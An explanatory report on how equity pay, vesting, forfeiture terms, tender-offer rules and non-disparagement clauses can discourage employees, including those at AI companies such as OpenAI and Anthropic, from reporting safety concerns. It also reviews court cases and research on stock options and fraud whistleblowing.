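# Equity compensation and non-disparagement agreements as deterrents to speaking out

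## Company equity, employment contracts and the costs of speaking out

Equity compensation is pay in the form of a share in a company's value. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company. Technology companies, including those that build artificial intelligence, often use both, and together they can make it expensive for an employee to report danger or wrongdoing. Suppose an engineer learns that managers released a product after it failed a safety test. Much of the engineer's wealth may be in company shares that the engineer cannot yet sell, and a contract from years earlier may limit what the engineer can say about the employer. The engineer can report the release to a manager, a government agency, an outside expert or a journalist, or keep quiet. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people withhold lawful speech for fear of the consequences. The risk to the engineer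 depends on the terms of the equity, the wording of the contract and who receives the report.

### How equity pay works

In an equity grant, a company awards an employee a number of units on a stated date. The employee comes to own them outright as they vest, typically in monthly, quarterly or yearly instalments, according to NASPP, an association for people who run stock plans. The most common vesting schedule is four years, according to Forge Global, a marketplace for private-company shares. Many schedules begin with a "cliff", a period (usually a year) in which nothing vests.

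A grant of 4,800 units might vest evenly over 48 months, with a one-year cliff. Someone who leaves after eleven months gets nothing. Someone who leaves after thirty months has 3,000 vested units and normally loses the other 1,800. An employer can therefore take away unvested equity by dismissing the employee, without any special clause. Vested equity is pay for work already done, and a departing employee would ordinarily expect to keep it. Some contracts nevertheless include forfeiture terms, which take equity away, for example after a breach or a refusal to sign something.

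The units themselves come in several forms:

- A stock option is a right to buy a set number of shares later at a fixed price. With 1,000 options at $10, an employee can pay $10,000 for shares worth $50,000 if the price has risen to $50. Carta, which sells equity-management software, notes that the holder usually has only a limited "exercise window" in which to do so.
- A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise of shares that the company delivers once the employee has met the conditions, with no purchase price to pay.
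- Restricted stock consists of actual shares that the company may buy back at cost until they vest. According to Holloway's *How Equity Is Granted*, it goes mostly to executives and very early hires.
- A profit unit is a claim on a company's future profits or growth and not a share of its stock. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, long paid staff in what it called profit participation units, which Sherwood News contrasted with the RSUs and options usual elsewhere. Since the company's restructuring in October 2025 its employees have held regular equity, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains.

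Large private companies often move from options to what the law firm Goodwin (2023) calls "double-vest" RSUs. These vest only if the employee stays for a set period and the company lists its shares on a stock exchange or is sold. An engineer can work all four years and still own no shares, because the engineer does not control whether the company lists or is sold. Goodwin warned that the awards might expire before a listing, and noted pent-up demand among employees to sell.

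Even employees who own their shares find them hard to sell while the company is private. Stockholders in a listed company can sell on any trading day, but a private company's shares have no public market, and the company usually restricts private sales too. Its employees mostly wait for a listing, a takeover or a tender offer, which is an organised sale in which holders may sell some of their shares on terms the company largely controls. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was in this position until November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, confirms that its Class A common stock had no public market before the offering. OpenAI is still private, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts its expected listing in the first half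 of 2027.

Employees may not be able to sell all their shares as soon as a company lists. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), when its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held stock worth a combined $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). Most of it stayed under lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a period after the listing. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), directors (other than the founders), officers, consultants, and current and former employees could sell up to 315 million shares in total on the first day. Further batches, including other investors' shares, become available for sale from 15 December and through the following year. During those months, a good part of an employee's wealth still depends on the company's share price.

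Companies have ordinary reasons for offering equity that vests over time. A young firm with little cash can compete for staff by offering shares that may grow in value. According to NASPP, vesting ties the reward to long-term contribution and stops short-term hires from leaving with a piece of the company before they have shown commitment. In a sample prospectus published by the law firm Cooley, the company describes equity as a link to long-term performance, a way to align executives with shareholders and "an important retention tool". None of these aims is to keep employees silent. But a retention tool works by giving people a reason not to part with their employer, and that reason still applies when they would be parting over a safety complaint.

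### What the contracts forbid

A confidentiality clause is a promise not to disclose specified non-public information, whether or not the information reflects badly on the company. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even with true or public information. One sentence can breach either clause without touching the other:

- "The company finished training its next model in March, and the model passed every safety test." If the company has not announced this, the sentence breaches a confidentiality clause, though it is praise.
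- "The safety report on the company's website is careless work, and its managers should be ashamed of it." This gives away no secret. It breaches a non-disparagement clause.

Most warnings worth hearing would breach both, since they combine an undisclosed fact with a criticism.

Non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses can be very broad. *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) quotes a non-disclosure clause from the Weinstein Company, the film producer, that went well beyond scripts and budgets to cover any "confidential, private, and/or non-public information" about the "personal, social, or business activities" of the company and the people connected with it. The paper's example of a non-disparagement agreement, from TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, barred remarks that might disparage the company,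 its officers or its investors "in any manner likely to be harmful", even if the remarks were true. Defamation law generally doesn't apply to true statements, so a clause of this kind forbids speech that the company could not otherwise sue over. Both kinds of clause often have no end date and still bind people long after they have left the company.

Some writers use "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement) only for confidentiality agreements, but Arnow-Richman and colleagues also include non-disparagement agreements, which they treat as a particularly broad type of NDA. They cite estimates that an NDA or something similar binds between 33% and 57% of US workers, and that 73% of workers in computer and mathematical jobs report having one. The first range is unsurprisingly wide, since some of these agreements forbid signers from disclosing that the agreement exists. The figures also don't show how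 many people have promised not to criticise their employer, as opposed to promising to keep its secrets.

Employees may encounter clauses that restrict their speech at several points. New hires sign confidentiality terms among other compulsory forms, and staff handbooks and codes of conduct may add more later. An equity grant comes with its own agreement, which can make the award conditional on promises about speech. Departing employees may receive a separation agreement, a contract that usually gives them money or another benefit in return for giving up legal claims and making other promises. Settlements of workplace disputes often contain similar terms.

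The timing of a non-disparagement agreement matters a good deal. A new hire who promises silence does not yet know anything troubling and can still turn the job down. A departing employee may know exactly what the promise would cover, and may also need the money. Bullock and Arnold (2025) recount in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI pressed departing employees to accept very broad clauses or lose their vested equity, which led to a public dispute in 2024.

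There are strong reasons to allow some confidentiality. Arnow-Richman and colleagues, who want much tighter limits on NDAs, accept that companies may use them to protect trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold, who work on AI law and favour more protection for whistleblowers, worry that an overly generous law would let a disgruntled employee take technical secrets to a competitor with impunity. OpenAI (2026) also cites national security as a reason to protect its trade secrets by contract. Victims of misconduct may also want a settlement that keeps their experience private.

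None of these reasons does much to justify a non-disparagement clause that covers public facts, because public facts are not secret. Such a clause protects a reputation. That may be fair to bargain for when two sides want to end a dispute and both promise restraint, but it is harder to defend as a standard term for everyone who leaves. According to Arnow-Richman and colleagues, lawyers also regularly encourage firms to use broad NDAs partly to discourage employees from describing bad experiences at work.

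### Who receives the report

An employee can raise a concern with broadly five audiences: managers and others inside the company, regulators and law enforcement, outside experts, the press, and the public. The same statement can be safe or ruinous for the employee depending on who receives it. A protected disclosure is a report that a statute shields from retaliation, and normally both its content and its recipient must qualify.

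Employers encourage staff to raise concerns internally, which disturbs the company least. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in January 2026, directs staff to their manager, to the human resources, compliance or legal departments, or to an anonymous line that has run since April 2024. It also affirms their right to go to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, and the California Attorney General's Office. But AIWI, a group that advises insiders at AI companies, points out that internal policies create legally enforceable rights only if they do so expressly and no employment contract disclaims them.

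Whistleblower statutes are written mainly for reports to regulators, but the content of a report often leaves it unprotected. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, publicly misdescribes the test results and releases the model. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025, it was quite uncertain whether any of this broke a law, and the main California whistleblower statute covered only reports of lawbreaking. An employee who was dismissed for telling an agency in confidence might have had no remedy. California has since extended protection to some reports of catastrophic risk. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Bullock and Arnold supported, would cover reports of "substantial and specific" dangers even where no law forbids them, but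 only reports made to appropriate officials or within the company.

Outside experts are in some ways the natural people to consult about a technical danger, but the law does little to protect employees who consult them. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation. Nolan quotes Bullock as saying that California protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they go to the government, law enforcement or people inside the company, but not when they go to private third parties or the press. Bullock thought disclosures to outside safety groups probably should not be protected, but declined to judge whether these dismissals were right.

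OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers because an investigation found they had breached clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers allege that the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outsiders, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, maintains that they kept to the working norms of the time and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. The three are well placed to hear of such fear, but they are also parties to the dispute, so their letter is weak evidence of how far any fear has spread. The letter does show why it matters whom employees speak to. People who work on AI safety regard consulting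 outside specialists as part of the job, and Bullock knows of no statute that protects it.

Disclosures to the press and the public get the least legal protection, though these may be the only audiences left when managers have dismissed a concern and no regulator has authority over it. Bullock and Arnold note that the federal bill would, "for better or worse", leave out disclosures to the media and to watchdog groups. Non-disparagement clauses also matter most for these disclosures, because such clauses forbid public criticism.

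### What speaking can cost

The most familiar risk of speaking out is losing one's job. Employees with equity lose more than their salary, because they normally forfeit whatever has not vested. The company may also sue for breach of contract, even after the person has retired, and seek damages or a court order. Bullock and Arnold think the threat of such a suit could discourage people from speaking out even where the suit would fail.

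A contract may also let the company cancel equity that an employee has already earned. Or the company may leave the equity in place but exclude the former employee from tender offers, so they still own the shares but cannot sell them. To someone who needs money for a large tax bill or a house, the two outcomes may feel similar.

The remaining cost is a fall in the value of the employee's holdings, which can happen without any retaliation. If an employee has $2 million in company stock and a public warning takes 5% off the price, the employee loses $100,000, and colleagues lose money too. Anonymity helps against dismissal, lawsuits and forfeiture while it lasts, but it doesn't prevent the fall in share price. A quiet report to a manager may leave the price untouched, and an employee who expects to hold the stock for years could even gain if the report heads off a worse scandal later.

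## Whether owning shares or options makes employees keep quiet

Owning equity can discourage employees from speaking out, because a warning can lower the value of their own shares, but it can also give them a reason to speak out. One well-known study of accounting fraud supports the view that equity keeps employees quiet, but the evidence is weaker than press coverage of the study suggests.

### The incentive without any threat

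In the earlier example, an employee with $2 million in company stock would lose $100,000 if exposing a problem took 5% off the price. Silence could also cost them money, because the problem might come out later and take more off the price, say 20%, or $400,000. The expected cost of silence is $40,000 if the employee sees a 10% chance of that happening before they can sell, and $200,000 if they see a 50% chance. Speaking up is cheaper once the chance exceeds 25%. The numbers are invented, but they show why timing matters. An employee who can sell next month has more reason to keep quiet than one who must hold the stock for five years, because the problem has less time to come out before they sell.

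Equity could in principle make employees better watchdogs. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, raise this possibility for staff with large option holdings, whose interests may match those of other shareholders. Cooper, Fang and Wan (2025), in *Employee Ownership and Promotive Voice*, used data on employees of 14 US companies to compare two reasons ownership might make people more forthcoming at work, a feeling of ownership and a shared financial interest. However, promotive voice means offering ideas for improvement, which is very different from reporting a cover-up.

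Early exposure of fraud benefits all the shareholders, but the person who reports it takes the risk alone, which weakens the watchdog theory. Dyck and colleagues studied frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed fraud under their own names, 82% were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered. An employee who would profit from exposure therefore still has good reason to hope that a colleague will report the fraud instead.

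Options may give employees a stronger reason to keep quiet than shares do, because a fall in the share price reduces their value by a larger percentage. Suppose the share price is $50. One employee has 200 shares, worth $10,000. Another has 1,000 options with an exercise price of $40, which would also yield $10,000 if exercised today. If the share price falls 20%, to $40, the shares are still worth $8,000, but exercising the options yields nothing. A small percentage fall in the share price reduces the exercise value of an option by that percentage times S/(S − K), where S is the share price and K is the exercise price. In this example the multiplier is 50/10, or 5. For an early employee whose exercise price is $10, it is only 50/40, or 1.25, so the options lose value at a similar rate to shares.

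New options are the most likely to become worthless if the share price falls, since companies usually set the exercise price at the market price on the day of the grant. If accounting fraud is inflating the share price that day, the options will probably be worth exercising only if the price stays inflated.

However, *Managerial Incentives and Corporate Fraud* (Johnson, 2009) summarises research on executives which concluded that ordinary shares are a greater temptation to commit fraud than options, because shareholders have more to lose. Once the share price is well below the exercise price, an option holder has little left to lose, while a shareholder loses more with every further fall. Both arguments are correct but incomplete. A dollar's worth of options, measured by exercise value, loses more in a moderate fall than a dollar's worth of shares, but a single share always loses at least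 as much as a single option. Whether shares or options give an employee more reason to keep quiet depends on the exercise price and on how many of each the employee has.

### The study of options and whistleblowing

The most direct evidence comes from *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016). The study examined whether companies grant rank-and-file employees more options while misreporting their finances, and whether companies that grant more are less likely to have a whistleblower.

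The researchers drew their cases from a Stanford database of shareholder class actions, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016). The sample contains 784 cases filed against 663 companies from 1996 to 2011 and covers 1,243 years of alleged violations. The control group is every company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that faced no such allegation. Because the cases are lawsuits, some of the alleged misreporting may never have happened.

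Call and colleagues measured options as a percentage of the company's shares. According to Posner, who covered the study for the law firm Cooley, they defined whistleblowing as an employee going to a regulator or the media. This includes US qui tam suits, in which a private person sues over fraud against the government and keeps part of what the government recovers. Complaints made only within the company would not be counted.

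ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, covered a talk that Call gave on the results. The averages were:

| Companies and period | Options granted to rank-and-file employees, % of shares outstanding |
|---|---|
| Control companies | 1.62 |
| Misreporting companies, before the misreporting | 2.17 |
| Misreporting companies, during it | 2.49 |
| Misreporting companies, after it | 1.67 |
| During misreporting, no employee whistleblower | 2.44 |
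| During misreporting, employee whistleblower | 1.37 |

Employees' accumulated options showed a similar gap. Posner notes that employees at misreporting companies without a whistleblower held options on 6.14% of the shares, compared with 3.47% at those with one.

The results are better known as percentages. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*, reports that companies issued 14% more options during misreporting and 32% fewer afterwards, and that companies with no whistleblower issued 78% more. The averages in the table give nearly the same figures (15%, 33% and 78%), but only if the 14% is the rise over the companies' own earlier level. Morris describes it as a comparison with companies that nobody had accused, and the difference between those averages is 54%.

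The 78% figure should be treated with caution, partly because few of the companies may have had a whistleblower. Morris puts the share at about 10%, which would be about 66 of the 663. The average for all misreporting companies, 2.49%, is also higher than the averages for the two groups that make them up, 2.44% and 1.37%. This is impossible if both calculations use the same companies and years with the same weights, so the whistleblower comparison must use somewhat different data.

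Call and colleagues call the extra options "consistent with managements' incentives to discourage employee whistle-blowing". As Posner notes, they concede that they cannot observe employees' motives or completely rule out other explanations. Rajgopal went further in the press release that Athens CEO carried, making the causal claim that even a small increase in stock-based incentives can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing, although the study shows only correlations.

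### Other explanations

In a critical reply published alongside the study, Sloan (2016) called the evidence intriguing but "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects", and asked for further research to rule out alternative explanations. Some of those explanations can be checked against the published averages.

The misreporting companies may simply have been the kind that grants a lot of options. Young, fast-growing firms often do, and they may also be tempted to hide a bad quarter from investors who expect growth. The averages give this explanation considerable support. Before any alleged misreporting, these companies were already granting 2.17%, against 1.62% at the control companies. That difference of 0.55 percentage points is nearly two-thirds of the 0.87-point gap during the alleged misreporting.

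Managers may have been buying silence when option grants rose from 2.17% to 2.49% during the misreporting and fell afterwards. But Bergman and Jenter (2007) found that companies grant options broadly when employees are likely to be too optimistic about the stock. Inflated earnings would make employees too optimistic, and exposure of the fraud would end that optimism. Companies might therefore grant more options during the fraud and fewer after it, even if they weren't trying to deter whistleblowers.

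A company that wants to give each employee a fixed dollar amount in options needs fewer of them when its share price is high. An inflated price should therefore have reduced the number of options granted, but the number rose. This favours Call and colleagues because it means the increase did not result from how they measured grants, though it does not rule out employee optimism.

Causation could also run from options to misreporting. Employees with a lot of options gain from a high share price, and some can help raise it. Kip Holderness, Adrienna Huffman and Melissa Lewis-Western report in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* that increases in rank-and-file options go with more earnings management, meaning steps that mislead investors about performance. They found this link for business decisions, such as granting customers overly lenient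 credit or producing too much inventory, but found no link for accounting judgments. The link was stronger at companies with fewer employees and weaker where boards were more independent.

Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues (2022) found a related result in *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality*, using detailed pay records for accounting staff. Companies that paid these employees relatively well tended to issue better financial reports, but the reports tended to be worse where the pay was contingent instead of fixed.

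Both studies support the idea that ordinary employees respond to incentives in their pay. But they complicate the narrower claim that managers use options to buy silence, because they offer another explanation for why misreporting and heavy option grants occur together. An employee who helped inflate the numbers also has reasons to keep quiet that go well beyond the value of their options.

A harder problem is that the sample contains only companies whose fraud was detected. Morris notes that companies which granted even more options may have escaped detection. If so, the study understates the effect. But the same selection can also make options appear to have an effect when they have none. For example, there might be 100 dull companies that grant few options and 100 fashionable ones that grant many, all of them committing fraud. Insiders expose five in each group, so options make no difference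 to whether people speak. Journalists, short sellers and lawyers watch fashionable companies more closely, so they catch another 45 of those but only ten more dull ones. A researcher who looks only at the companies that got caught will find whistleblowers at five of 15 dull companies (33%) and five of 50 fashionable ones (10%). Options would appear to have silenced people, and the published averages can't rule this out.

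The sums involved are also small. At a company worth $5 billion with 10,000 employees, the gap in accumulated options between companies with and without whistleblowers (6.14% minus 3.47%) would come to options on about $13,000 worth of stock per employee. If exposure took 30% off the share price, the average holder would lose at most about $4,000 on those extra options. That seems unlikely to decide whether someone who already expects to be fired speaks out. Companies do not spread options evenly, and the people who know about a fraud may hold far more than average. But the study would need to show that, and it cannot do so with company-wide totals.

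Generous grants might also keep employees quiet by making them content. Lazarus (2025), in *Skyrocketing CEO pay can lead to huge corporate culture problems*, reports on research linking wide pay gaps between chief executives and workers to discontent and a greater likelihood of whistleblowing. An employee who feels fairly treated may give the company the benefit of the doubt without thinking about the share price. That goodwill would presumably survive a fall in the price, while a financial incentive to stay quiet might not.

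Dyck and colleagues tested whether people with a financial stake in a company's stock were more likely to expose fraud there, and found no significant effect. The result did not change when they added to this group the employees of companies where staff held an average of more than $6,699 each in options, the top quarter of their sample. This counts against the theory that options make employees more likely to expose fraud. It is much weaker evidence on whether options keep employees quiet, since the sample included only 27 employee whistleblowers.

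Their evidence on rewards is stronger, and it makes the premise of the options study more believable. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government is a major customer and qui tam suits can pay whistleblowers 15% to 30% of the money recovered. They exposed 14% in industries without such suits. Three whistleblowers in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Dyck and colleagues tested whether regulation or flatter hierarchies explained the difference, and the healthcare effect remained. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017), a laboratory experiment, also found that financial rewards significantly increased reporting.

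If financial rewards get people to speak, employees may well keep quiet to avoid losing their shares or options. But the rewards in these cases were far larger than a typical option grant, and money is not everyone's main motive. According to ProMarket, a 2013 study by Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young used a survey of about 42,000 federal employees and found that moral concerns mattered more to decisions about reporting than personal benefit did.

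### Experiments

Experiments avoid the problem of undetected fraud because the researchers choose the situation and assign each participant a type of pay. But the participants have no job or wealth at stake, and they report only what they think they would do.

Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, recruited 211 people who had received stock options from an employer. Most were managers or executives. Each read about a department manager who discovers that a superior is repeatedly recording expenses as assets, which overstates the company's profit. The department manager receives about 80% of yearly pay in options. Scheetz and colleagues varied two features of those options:

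- A quarter of the options became available either the next day or in four years.
- The exercise price was either $20 or $40, with the shares at $30. At $20 the options are "in the money", meaning that exercising them would yield a profit.

Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report the superior through an anonymous hotline. People with valuable options about to vest were the most willing, with an average of 6.04, although the simple share-price incentive should have made them the most reluctant. People whose options were out of the money and four years from vesting came next, at 5.80. The two remaining combinations averaged about 5.4 to 5.5, judging by the averages the paper gives for each feature separately. The highest and lowest groups differed by about a third of a standard deviation, which is modest.

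Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people think concretely about money they will get soon and act quickly to protect the company, but think more abstractly and morally when the money is further off. Only the part about concrete thinking had statistical support. The researchers also suggest that some participants may have meant to sell before reporting. Of those whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell on discovering the fraud, and 85% of the people asked knew that this was insider trading. But willingness to report did not correlate with willingness to sell, so this doesn't explain the result very well either.

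The researchers also compared the option holders with a control group of 216 salaried workers. The control group averaged 5.85 and the option holders 5.69, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily be due to chance. Scheetz and colleagues take this as support for Sloan, but the support is weak because 57% of the control group had held stock options at some point. The groups also differed in other ways (76% of the control group were men, against 58% of the option holders), and the paper carries a notice that it is being substantially revised. Far more people say they would report fraud than actually do, and nearly everyone in this survey answered close to the top of the scale, which made it hard to detect what keeps people silent.

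*The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) describes an experiment that compared managers paid in restricted stock with managers paid in unrestricted stock, with and without large rewards for whistleblowing. When large rewards were available, restricted stock made managers more likely to report than unrestricted stock did. Without them, restricted stock could undermine reporting.

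The difference makes sense given who can sell their shares. Rose and colleagues, as quoted by Scheetz and colleagues, point out that managers with unrestricted stock can sell before anyone blows the whistle. That gives them a reason to keep quiet until they have sold. Managers with restricted stock have to hold their shares through any fall in price that the news causes. A large reward can make up for that loss, but without one they have to bear it. The same shares can therefore discourage speaking out in one legal setting and not in another, which may be one reason why studies of equity and whistleblowing disagree.

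Call and colleagues could not observe this interaction. The main US reward programme for reporting securities fraud took effect only in August 2011, as Posner notes, so it hardly overlaps with their cases. According to Scheetz and colleagues, Call and colleagues also had no data on vesting periods.

### From accounting fraud to safety concerns

All of this research is about money, and most of it covers companies with a public share price. An engineer worried about product safety at a private company is in a different situation in several ways. Some of these differences make equity more likely to keep the engineer quiet, and others make it less likely.

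Accounting fraud exists largely to raise the share price, so exposing it nearly always lowers the price. A safety warning is less closely tied to the share price. It may not affect a company's value if customers and regulators ignore it, and a private company has no daily price to fall. But a warning can delay a listing or spoil the next sale of shares, which matters a great deal to employees whose restricted stock units pay nothing until the company lists or is bought. These units are fragile in some of the ways options are, because a delay of a few years may make them worthless.

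Employees of private companies also can't sell their shares quietly on the open market before speaking out, so they are closer to the managers with restricted stock in the experiment by Rose and colleagues. They are also usually closer to the managers who weren't offered a large reward for reporting, because the large US rewards are for reporting securities violations and fraud against the government, and a dangerous product may involve neither. Restricted stock discouraged reporting most under these conditions, but the experiment asked managers about fraud in an imagined case, so the result may not carry over to these employees.

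One study, *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022), compares public and private companies. It found that people at public companies tend to be more willing to report wrongdoing when their restricted stock takes longer to vest, while people at private companies tend to be more willing when it vests sooner. Technology start-ups are usually private and normally have long vesting periods, which suggests that their employees may be less willing to report. But the study used executive-style pay and general questions about whistleblowing, and no theory had confidently predicted the reversal, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a pay scheme around it.

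There is even less evidence that equity pay affects conduct outside accounting. Researchers at the University of Exeter Business School studied a 2006 accounting rule that led companies to cut executives' stock options, and found that workplace violations declined as a result. They attribute the decline to chief executives taking fewer risks. The finding suggests that equity can influence how safely a company operates, but it does not show whether staff who saw the violations kept quiet because of their own shares.

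The biggest difference may be the amount of money. In the data that Dyck and colleagues used, an average of $6,699 in options per employee put a company in the top quarter. Anthropic's staff hold an average of nearly $44 million in stock each, based on figures Compton reported. A 5% fall in the share price would reduce that holding by $2.2 million. Holdings surely differ enormously between early and recent employees, and someone who has already sold enough shares to live on may feel freer to speak than a colleague who relies on a salary to pay a mortgage. Still, the main reason to doubt the options study was that the sums looked too small to change anyone's mind, and that objection is weaker at a leading AI company, where the sums are much larger.

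The best argument that equity encourages honesty is weaker for safety problems than for accounting fraud. Fraud eventually hurts shareholders, so an employee who expects to hold the stock for years may gain by stopping it early. But an unsafe product can mostly harm people outside the company. If the company never has to pay for that harm, the employee's shares give them no financial reason to speak up, however long they hold them.

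## How employees can lose equity or the chance to sell it

An employer can impose a loss on one employee, whereas a fall in the share price hurts every shareholder. It can dismiss an employee before their equity vests, cancel equity they have already earned, or buy it back against their wishes. After they leave, it can let their options expire or exclude them from share sales open to their colleagues. Whether the employee can contest these actions depends on the type of equity, the wording of the plan and which state's law applies.

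### Dismissal before vesting

Unvested equity is the easiest to take away. California law presumes that an employer may dismiss an employee at will, without giving a reason, and vesting then stops under the terms of the grant. The company doesn't need to accuse the employee of breaching any agreement.

In *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009), the California Supreme Court ruled that a stockbroker who resigned before his restricted stock vested could not recover the pay he had given up for it. David Schachter had chosen to take 5% of his 1995 pay in this stock, which he got at a 25% discount and which would vest after two years. He resigned in March 1996 and lost all 82 shares. The court agreed that restricted stock counts as wages, but held that employees earn incentive pay only when they meet its conditions, and Schachter had not stayed for two years. Citigroup would also have owed him nothing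 if it had dismissed him for cause, which usually means misconduct.

The court treated dismissal without a valid cause differently. One side of a contract may not stop the other from finishing the job and then refuse to pay, so the dismissed employee may be able to claim a proportionate share of the promised award. This would help someone whose whole grant vests after four years and who is dismissed after three. It would help most technology workers less, because their equity vests monthly and they have usually received their proportionate share already. They would still lose the equity they could have earned by staying.

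A whistleblower who proves illegal retaliation may be able to recover more. But in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) describe the case law on unvested equity as thin and contested. Courts have sometimes awarded damages for lost equity but have also called such damages speculative. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to settle the matter by naming equity in the bill. They cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity.

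### Cancellation of vested equity

Some plans also cancel vested equity when the company dismisses someone for cause. One example is the plan in *Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024), a California Court of Appeal case. Gautam Shah worked for Skillz, a mobile gaming company, and the plan cancelled all his options if the company dismissed him for cause. The plan let the board decide what counted as cause, and its definition of cause included a "material breach" of his confidentiality agreement.

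In January 2018, while pressing for a promotion and more pay, Shah forwarded a confidential business report from his work email to his personal account. Two days later an executive had Shah's emails searched, a committee recommended dismissal without speaking to him, and the company dismissed him that afternoon. He lost vested options on about 60,000 shares.

Shah sued, and a jury found that Skillz had breached its contracts with him and awarded him more than $11.5 million, which the trial judge cut to about $4.4 million. In April 2024, more than six years after Skillz fired him, the appeal court ordered a judgment of $6,694,000. It also held that stock options are not wages under California's Labor Code, because they are rights to buy shares and not "amounts" of pay. Shah could therefore recover the value of his options but not punitive damages or his lawyers' fees.

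Shah was not a whistleblower, but an employee collecting evidence of a safety problem might well forward a document to a personal account too. The company could call this a breach of confidentiality and cancel the employee's vested options, whatever its real motive. The employee might eventually win, as Shah did, but would have to pay for years of litigation without the equity.

Losing the equity doesn't necessarily release an employee from the promises that came with it. Hall's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds that Consideration for Restrictive Covenants Is Determined* describes a February 2026 ruling about Alan Doorly, an executive who set up a competing company while still employed. His employer dismissed him for cause, and he lost his vested and unvested units. A lower court had held that his promises, which included confidentiality, became unenforceable when he lost the units he had received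 for them. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed because the units had value when he signed. On that reasoning, an employee could lose all the equity received for a promise of silence and still be bound by it.

A company can also cancel equity over a breach that occurs after the employee has left. Award agreements often say that a holder who breaks a confidentiality or non-compete clause forfeits the award, according to *Court Holds That Equity Forfeiture Made Restrictive Covenants Unenforceable* (2025), a post on a blog for specialists in executive pay. The post says that, ideally, "the very thought of forfeiting their valuable equity" deters people from breaking these clauses.

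### Expiring options and forced repurchases

Departing employees can lose vested options even if nobody wants to punish them. The Skillz plan gave people dismissed without cause three months to exercise their options. Shah would have needed only about $26,000 to exercise all of his, because he had joined early and his exercise prices were low. A later hire with 50,000 options at an exercise price of $40 would need $2 million to buy shares in a private company that they could not readily sell, and might owe tax as well. If they can't raise the money, the options expire without the company making a decision they could challenge. A company can usually agree to extend the deadline, however, which gives people who are about to leave a reason to stay on good terms with it.

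A repurchase clause lets the company buy back shares after a stated event, whether or not the holder wants to sell. If the company pays the full current value, the holder loses only future growth, but if it pays the original cost, the holder may lose nearly all of the shares' value.

The contract may also let the company judge whether the event has happened. The partnership agreement of Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm, let the managing partner decide "in its sole and absolute discretion" that a former partner had breached certain obligations. The decision had to be made in good faith but was final. The firm would then redeem the person's units at a price set by the agreement and stop all further payments.

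Holders can still argue in court over what the clause covers. In one Delaware case, the company could repurchase the equity only after a material breach of a "restrictive covenant", so Vice Chancellor Slights had to decide whether a non-disparagement clause counted as one.

### Exclusion from tender offers

In a tender offer, the company normally helps set the price, decides who may take part and caps how much each person may sell. If it excludes a former employee, they may have to wait years for another chance to sell. Because they still own their shares, they would have little to sue over unless a contract had promised them access.

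The rules of a tender offer can limit how much stock former employees sell. Goldman (2024) reports in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees* that the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock at $210 a share in a tender offer in late 2024. Sellers needed stock units that OpenAI had issued more than two years earlier, and each could sell at most $10 million. Holders had about $2 billion of eligible stock, so up to $400 million of it might go unsold. Current employees had priority, and former employees were guaranteed sales of only $2 million each, so a former employee with $10 million to sell could have been left with $8 million in shares.

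These rules were more generous than OpenAI's previous ones, which had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors. Under the new rules, even Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2021, would apparently have qualified to sell any OpenAI shares they still held. But OpenAI could tighten the rules again for later sales.

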